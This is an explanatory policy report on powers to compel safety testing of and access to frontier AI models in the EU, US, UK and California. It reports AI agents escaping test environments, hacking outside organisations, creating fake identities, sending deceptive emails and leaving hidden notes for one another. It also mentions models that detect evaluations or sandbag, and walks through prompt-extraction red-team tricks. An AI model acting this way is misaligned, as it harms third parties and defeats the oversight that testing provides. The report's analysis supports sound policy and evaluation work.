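# Regulators' Powers to Order Safety Testing of General-Purpose AI and to Demand Access to Models

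## What it means to compel a test of an AI model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Union's AI Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page). The most capable of them at any given time are called frontier models. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, uses the term for general-purpose models at "the cutting edge of capability".

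Developers of general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, and several let outsiders test them too. A public authority compels a test when it uses legal power to make a developer test a model or open it to the authority's own testers. The EU has had such powers since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The United States and Britain have relied mainly on agreements with developers, though members of Congress have proposed bills to require testing.

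### How testers attack a model, and why effort matters

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is an evaluation in which the tester tries to make the model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards.

Suppose a shop's chatbot holds a discount code that it must not reveal. The tester asks for the code and the model refuses. The tester then asks for a short poem whose lines begin with the letters of the code, or claims to be the shop's manager, or asks in Welsh for the code spelled backwards. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the tester repeats each trick a few hundred times and records how often it works. The poem request, for example, might reveal the code in 3 of 200 runs. Testers of frontier models use similar methods to check for more serious dangers. They may ask for help with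 a pathogen, or run the model as an agent on an isolated practice network and count the machines it breaks into.

A test that finds no problems is weak evidence until the reader knows how hard the tester looked. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts will miss it about nine times in ten, and would need some 3,000 attempts to cut the chance of missing it to one in twenty. Repetition also finds only the tricks that somebody thought to try.

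A developer's own safety report can mislead even when nobody acts in bad faith. The developer picks the tests, decides how much staff and computing time to spend on them, and chooses what to publish. A team with a release date stops looking for problems earlier than a team without one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what outside testers can add. They bring methods the company may lack, and they can expose blind spots or badly set danger thresholds. If they keep access to the same version of a model over time, they can also rerun the company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only favorable results. Charnock and colleagues worry most about false negatives, where a model has a dangerous capability that no test has found.

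Developers still know their own models best, and some laws build on that. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is the main American example. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. How useful those checks are depends on what the government may legally ask for.

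### Four powers to find things out, and a fifth to act

People who call for "mandatory testing" can mean any of four legal powers, and a government may hold one of them without the others.

The mildest form of compulsion is a general duty on developers to test their models. It guarantees that some testing takes place, at the company's expense. But the company still designs the tests, so most of the weaknesses of self-reporting remain. If the duty is only to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a company can meet it with an afternoon of testing or with three months of it.

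An official who finds a gap in the resulting report needs the power to choose a further test and order the company to run it. In the chatbot example, the official might tell the shop to repeat the attacks in ten more languages, or with the safety filter switched off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines such a power for frontier models. Regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or more training before release if the first tests do not show that a model is acceptably safe.

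A demand for documents gives the regulator a company's existing test plans, raw results and internal reports. These can show what the company tested and what it left out, but the demand produces no new tests to fill the gaps. The EU has already used this kind of power. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reporting, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had sent requests for information to both companies by mid-October 2026. The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether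 the AI Act covers these incidents.

To run its own test, an authority needs access to the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a program send requests to a model that someone else runs) or through further technical means, including source code, and it may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can use this power to check whether a provider, the AI Act's word for a developer, is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Access can range from typing questions into the model to inspecting and altering its internal workings, and an authority limited to the more superficial kinds may find little.

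None of these four powers lets a regulator block a release or pull a model that is already on the market. That takes a further power to act on the result, which the EU also has. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats it as a separate and final stage, after documents and evaluation. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman reminded developers of this power, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

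A government may be able to examine an AI model without having the power to act on what it finds. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 under which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

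Within days the government did the reverse. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. It remains unclear whether anyone else validated it, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The order's legal basis was also uncertain, because lawyers disagree on whether a foreigner who uses a model on American servers receives an "export".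 The government therefore had a way to act, though perhaps not a lawful one, but no settled way to find out whether it should.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee draw the same distinctions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, with separate entries for the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification and power to halt deployment.

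### Bank examiners and drug regulators

Other industries have long been subject to compulsory scrutiny, and both sides of the AI debate borrow from them. Banking is the precedent for access. American law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank, and the supervisor has long kept resident teams at the largest banks. Examiners can ask to see a loan file without any incident or suspicion. They routinely see confidential material, and the bank cannot postpone an examination because the timing is inconvenient. The attraction for AI is that an authority with standing access would already know a model when something went wrong, whereas in June the American government was working from a rival company's report.

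The comparison with bank examination weakens because models differ from banks. A bank's loans and deposits sit in one institution, so an order to that institution deals with the problem. A model is a file of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Copying can take minutes. If the weights are stolen or deliberately published, an examiner at the developer's office supervises one copy among many. Banks also change slowly by comparison, while a developer may alter a model several times between two visits. And bank examiners have agreed measures, such as the ratio of capital to risky assets, for which AI testers have no real equivalent. Harker (2026) writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to check the AI systems that banks use, but this supervision covers the bank as a customer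 and not the model's developer.

Drug regulation has a different strength because the company carries the burden of proof. In the United States, the company designs, pays for and runs the trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the plan before the first patient takes the drug, can halt a trial, receives data on individual patients and can inspect the clinics. It can ask for another trial, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. This regime combines nearly everything in the list above except official testing, since the FDA does not normally run its own trials. It shows that a regulator can learn a lot from a company's tests if it sees the plan in advance and the raw data afterwards.

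Unlike a drug, however, a model can change after approval. Its developer can retrain it, loosen its filters or connect it to new tools, and customers can train it further, so the approved version may soon be out of use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than any drug company can remove a drug from pharmacies, as the June shutdown showed, but a recall has almost no effect if the developer has published the weights.

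The most awkward difference from drug regulation is timing. An unapproved drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside it, so it makes sense to require approval at the point of sale. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, however, got out of a testing environment, so a check at public release would have come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore suggests evaluations during training runs as well as after them.

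American politicians now mostly distance themselves from the comparison to drug regulation. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that in July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing.

### The case for compulsion and the case against

The argument for compulsion is that a developer can refuse, narrow or delay access when granting it is voluntary. There are examples of each, though some are clearer than others. In 2024 a committee of British MPs warned that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release, though Computer Weekly notes that the committee was relying on press reports. As an example of narrowed access, Charnock and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model that UK AISI and the testing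 organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate.

The standard example of delay is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes a negotiation in between. Anthropic was one obstacle, and the American export order was another. The order cut ENISA off in June while firms such as Cisco kept a preview version, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). A European legal demand could hardly have lifted the American licence requirement.

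Some developers now want compulsion themselves. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

Outside testing also has drawbacks. It takes up staff whom the developer needs elsewhere, and it can delay a release. It also creates a security risk, because a tester who may retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge can leak. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage both problems, and that the benefits may outweigh the burdens, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company that volunteers also sets the terms.

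The tests may not be good enough to deserve legal force. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) refers to models that can detect safety evaluations with high accuracy. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass an official test as easily as a private one, and the official pass would give the public false reassurance. Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, which is that regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies while regulating too late leaves the public exposed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, prefers to leave more to the industry and sees a voluntary document released in October by the White House and leading companies as a welcome path to self-regulation.

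Another fear is that a government would abuse the power. Three months before the June shutdown, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and Rasser concedes that some would call the June order retaliation. But Rasser concludes from the order that a statutory agency with fixed procedures would be harder to abuse than emergency orders and private pressure. This seems right about shutdowns but is less reassuring about access, since the agency would still be part of the government that the company had clashed with.

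Smaller countries also worry that regulation could leave them without the newest models. In December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). The EU is the obvious place to check that prediction. Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the EU's powers took effect, so it does not appear to be withdrawing from that regulated market. But access for one agency is weak evidence that developers will keep releasing their best models to European customers.

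## Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has passed a national law requiring developers to give government testers access to their general-purpose models. Both governments instead test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The company supplies a model, often before release, and government staff measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. If the company later changes its mind, officials cannot force it to continue.

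### The American agreements

The United States signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to do the testing. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release and work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

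Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined on 5 May 2026, in agreements announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a real concession because it lets testers measure a model's capabilities directly. When a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, for example, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its ability to help.

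According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, NIST announced in May that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total is not enough to establish how long the testers had with each model, what they found or whether any company changed its plans. CAISI can also test some models without an agreement. Its page at NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company.

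Some results have still become public. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws in their safeguards that CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had found. CAISI's testers had worked out how an attacker could take control of the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is about the best result voluntary testing can produce, since outsiders found a flaw the developer had missed and the developer wanted to fix it. It is weaker evidence of how a company would react to a finding it disliked, such as that a model should not go on sale.

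CAISI's standing has since become less clear. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The report, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raised concerns about the unit's independence. Those concerns were greater because the White House had been deeply involved since June in decisions about who may use new models.

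### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a second route to early access, alongside CAISI's agreements, and gave security agencies the main role (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The process starts with a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Because the tests are classified, developers can't be sure where the threshold lies, but they can ask the government whether a model under development meets it, and officials can share assessments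 "as appropriate".

A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public may get the model later than these partners do. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey called the cut a minor win for the technology industry and added that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

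The order also has developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, so officials have a say in who gets a new model as well as a chance to test it.

The order disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The section also sets no minimum depth of access, so a developer could offer an API and keep the internals closed, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

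Officials had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. They presented one to leading companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Most public information about it comes from press reports such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither phrase was clearly defined. A mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it. The framework appears to exclude models with openly published weights, which would leave out the Chinese releases that worry US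 officials most.

Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models as close as possible to launch. That timing suits a cyber agency that wants to know what is about to reach the public, but it does little about dangers during development. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Reviewers who started work a month before launch would not have seen those notes.

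### Has testing become approval?

On 4 December 2026 the newsletter Transformer described a new Senate bill that would require government approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The administration does not officially require such approval, so their remark depends on what officials have done in practice.

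The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company showed officials its launch plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and they asked it to hold back. On 26 June it released the model to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI described the limited release as a temporary step and said that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" in a post. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

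Anthropic had already taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because of the Commerce Department's June licence order. On the day of OpenAI's restricted launch, the government also let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it was "pleased" and would work with the government to widen access. Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days, even though the company had presented it as the safer version.

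In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes unnamed people who said that the administration would use it to decide which companies get new models early, and that future rollouts to partners would need explicit approval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that testing is voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

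Both accounts can be literally true. No statute compelled OpenAI to limit its launch, but the company could not treat the request as optional. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had used export controls to take a rival's newest products off the market. The government also has leverage as a customer. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's Claude models. Both companies were also exploring a sale of shares to the public, as O'Brien notes, so a sudden suspension would have come at a bad time. Control over the partner list also gives officials influence over companies that use AI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes early access as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and says applicants are confused about the programme.

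Observers across the political spectrum share Transformer's reading. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and argues that the separate steps add up to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view by 26 June. Its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order was really setting up involuntary preapproval. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this "shadow AI policy", meaning a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the system "almost vibes-based".

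Critics of the arrangement want different things. Thierer complains that it is arbitrary and burdensome. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote one of the bills for compulsory testing, objected to officials "deciding company by company who gets access" with no law or process behind them.

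"Approval before release" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6 and, retroactively, to Mythos 5. It is less certain that it describes a standing system, because the best-documented interventions date from June and July and involve two companies, and the accounts of what officials intended afterwards rely heavily on anonymous sources. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that refused a request and launched anyway. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the June order when advising on that question, and this may be enough to make the system work like a licensing requirement.

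A more basic fault of the practice, as a way of testing models, is that the benchmark is classified and the framework secret. A licensing regime normally publishes its criteria, so a rejected applicant knows what to fix. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said he found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. He may be wrong, since officials may have had other evidence. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown was based on a sound test, a poor one or something else.

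### The September accord and its auditors

In the autumn, the White House instead asked companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (formal name from Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

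Each company promised "robust internal controls", internal monitoring of model safety, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against unintended access to systems, an obvious response to that summer's hacking incidents. None of these steps gives government testers access to a model. The text leaves room for legal requirements later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

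Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei was more guarded, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The companies had already adopted or pledged some of the promised measures. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm.

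The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, the administration's AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee hold a first compliance review by that date.

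The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract. The dates still improve on the accord alone, because in January anyone can ask each company whom it hired. The answer may or may not be reassuring, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see and who pays them.

### Britain's institute

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation for longer than the United States. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of their next models before release, and the institute now called UK AISI has worked on that basis since. It has no statutory right to demand access to a model. The closest thing to a documented refusal is a complaint by MPs in 2024, which relied on press reports.

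More recent tests show that the institute can get deep access by asking. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety classifiers, which normally detect and block dangerous requests. The models then left the intended test environment. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing platform GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had targeted real systems. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

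The institute disclosed a failure in its own precautions and bad behaviour by two companies whose consent it depends on. Publishing this was more impressive because the episode is embarrassing for everyone involved. One case cannot show that the institute always publishes what it finds, but it is evidence against the suspicion that a tester without legal powers must avoid displeasing the companies it tests.

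Britain has moved away from legal compulsion. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was rejecting mandatory outside testing.

American policy would in any case limit what a British statute could achieve. The June licence order covered every foreign person, with no obvious exception for a friendly government's testers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the unpublished American framework also stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are not independent sources.) If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models even if developers were willing to provide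 it, and a British legal demand for access would place a developer under conflicting orders from the two governments.

### Do agreements bring better cooperation than orders?

Defenders of voluntary testing argue, plausibly, that a company that wants the testers' help may offer things no official would have known to request, while a company under a legal order hands over only what the order requires, after legal review. There is some evidence for this. CAISI has tested unreleased models and can receive them with safeguards removed, and UK AISI could switch off the filters on two of the most capable models in the world. OpenAI's one-day repair in 2025 also looks more like collaboration than compliance.

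The best evidence that developers are willing to be tested predates 12 June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, before the government had shut down anyone's model. Cooperation after that date is harder to interpret, because companies may be cooperating out of fear. The companies that sign are also the ones that expect testing to cause them little trouble, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would act.

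Even companies that agree to testing decide how long it lasts. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developer is generally regarded as friendly to outside testing. Under an agreement, testers who need more time can only ask for it. A legal minimum would help most with this problem, since it would guarantee testers a set period while still letting the company offer more.

The GPT-5.6 case points to a problem that defenders of agreements seem to underestimate. Voluntary testing works only while developers believe that showing a model early will not be used against them. OpenAI showed officials its model, and they asked the company to cut back the launch. The next developer might reasonably show less, or show it later. Asking CAISI's staff to report to the White House makes this worse, because it brings the people who run the tests closer to the people who decide on releases.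 A statute could at least limit the grounds on which officials may hold up a release, so that companies would know the risk of agreeing to tests.

There is not yet enough good experience with orders to compare them with testing by agreement. The EU's powers date only from August, and their best-known use so far is a request for information.

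## Rules that require developers to test their own models

Instead of relying on agreements, a government can require developers to test their own models, and can then check what they did. The EU, California, China and South Korea have some version of this rule, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ most in who decides how much testing is enough. The developer mostly decides in Europe and the American states, within limits that are tighter in Europe, while in China the government sets pass marks.

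### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it.

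That sentence does not specify how long the testers must try, what tools they need or whether anyone outside the company must take part. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of this detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and providers choose whether to sign it.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during development. The full assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluations must be reproducible and valid, so that a score reflects the model's abilities and not a bug in the test. They must also include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour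 that nobody predicted.

The Code's most demanding requirements concern elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. For example, if a criminal group could realistically retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, typing questions into a chat window is not an adequate test. Testers must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products, and use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test.

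The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but only as an example of what is appropriate. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less. Testing teams should also have enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, the teams should have access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

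These terms are specific enough for outsiders to judge developers' testing against them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares them with the published practices of eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud. Those practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and weapons tests that give the model five attempts at each task.

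### External evaluators and the exceptions

A signatory must have its model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and must give both adequate access, information, time and computing power. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This protects the evaluators, and also their tests, because a developer that collected the questions could train its next model to answer them well.

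The Code allows a provider to go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. The provider must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The provider can also do without them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship should rarely qualify, since it is usually meant to outperform the previous model, but smaller and cheaper versions may often qualify.

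The weak part of this exception is the choice of the older model. A provider may use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare a new model with one that nobody has put through the Code's full assessment.

Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

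### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office learns about the tests from the provider's Model Report. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how the provider ran and scored each test, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples. Random samples are useful because a company can't pick only favorable transcripts, and a reader may notice that a "failed" task was really a software error. A provider that used no outside evaluators must explain why.

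The report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit most of the report up to 15 business days late. The Office may therefore not see the full report until the public has been using the model for three weeks. This timing is reasonable for checking whether a company did the required testing, but poor for catching a dangerous model before release.

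The reader also has to accept many of the company's choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that the Code leaves providers to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One example comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a model that completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's rule and 40% at a company that counts refusals as failures. An official who compared the two scores without reading the method would think they came from very different models.

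### Providers that have not signed

Providers may show compliance by appropriate methods other than the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The same applies to a provider that does not follow a harmonised European standard. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

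In practice, the Code is the reference point even for companies that reject it. However, Article 55(1)(a) does not mention outside evaluators, so a non-signatory could argue that a strong internal programme is enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was.

The Code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Martino Lena describes the Code as creating a presumption of compliance, but the presumption in Article 55 attaches to harmonised standards. A developer that signed the Code but tested badly could therefore still be in breach, although it would know which tests the Commission expected to see.

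### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten subjects. These include how a developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses third parties to assess that risk, and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

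California's law makes a developer's own promises enforceable, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or require outside evaluation. A company must describe its approach to using third-party evaluators, and could presumably describe a modest one. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. It is also small relative to their revenue. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single violation can cost less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

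Developers must give some information to officials in confidence. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

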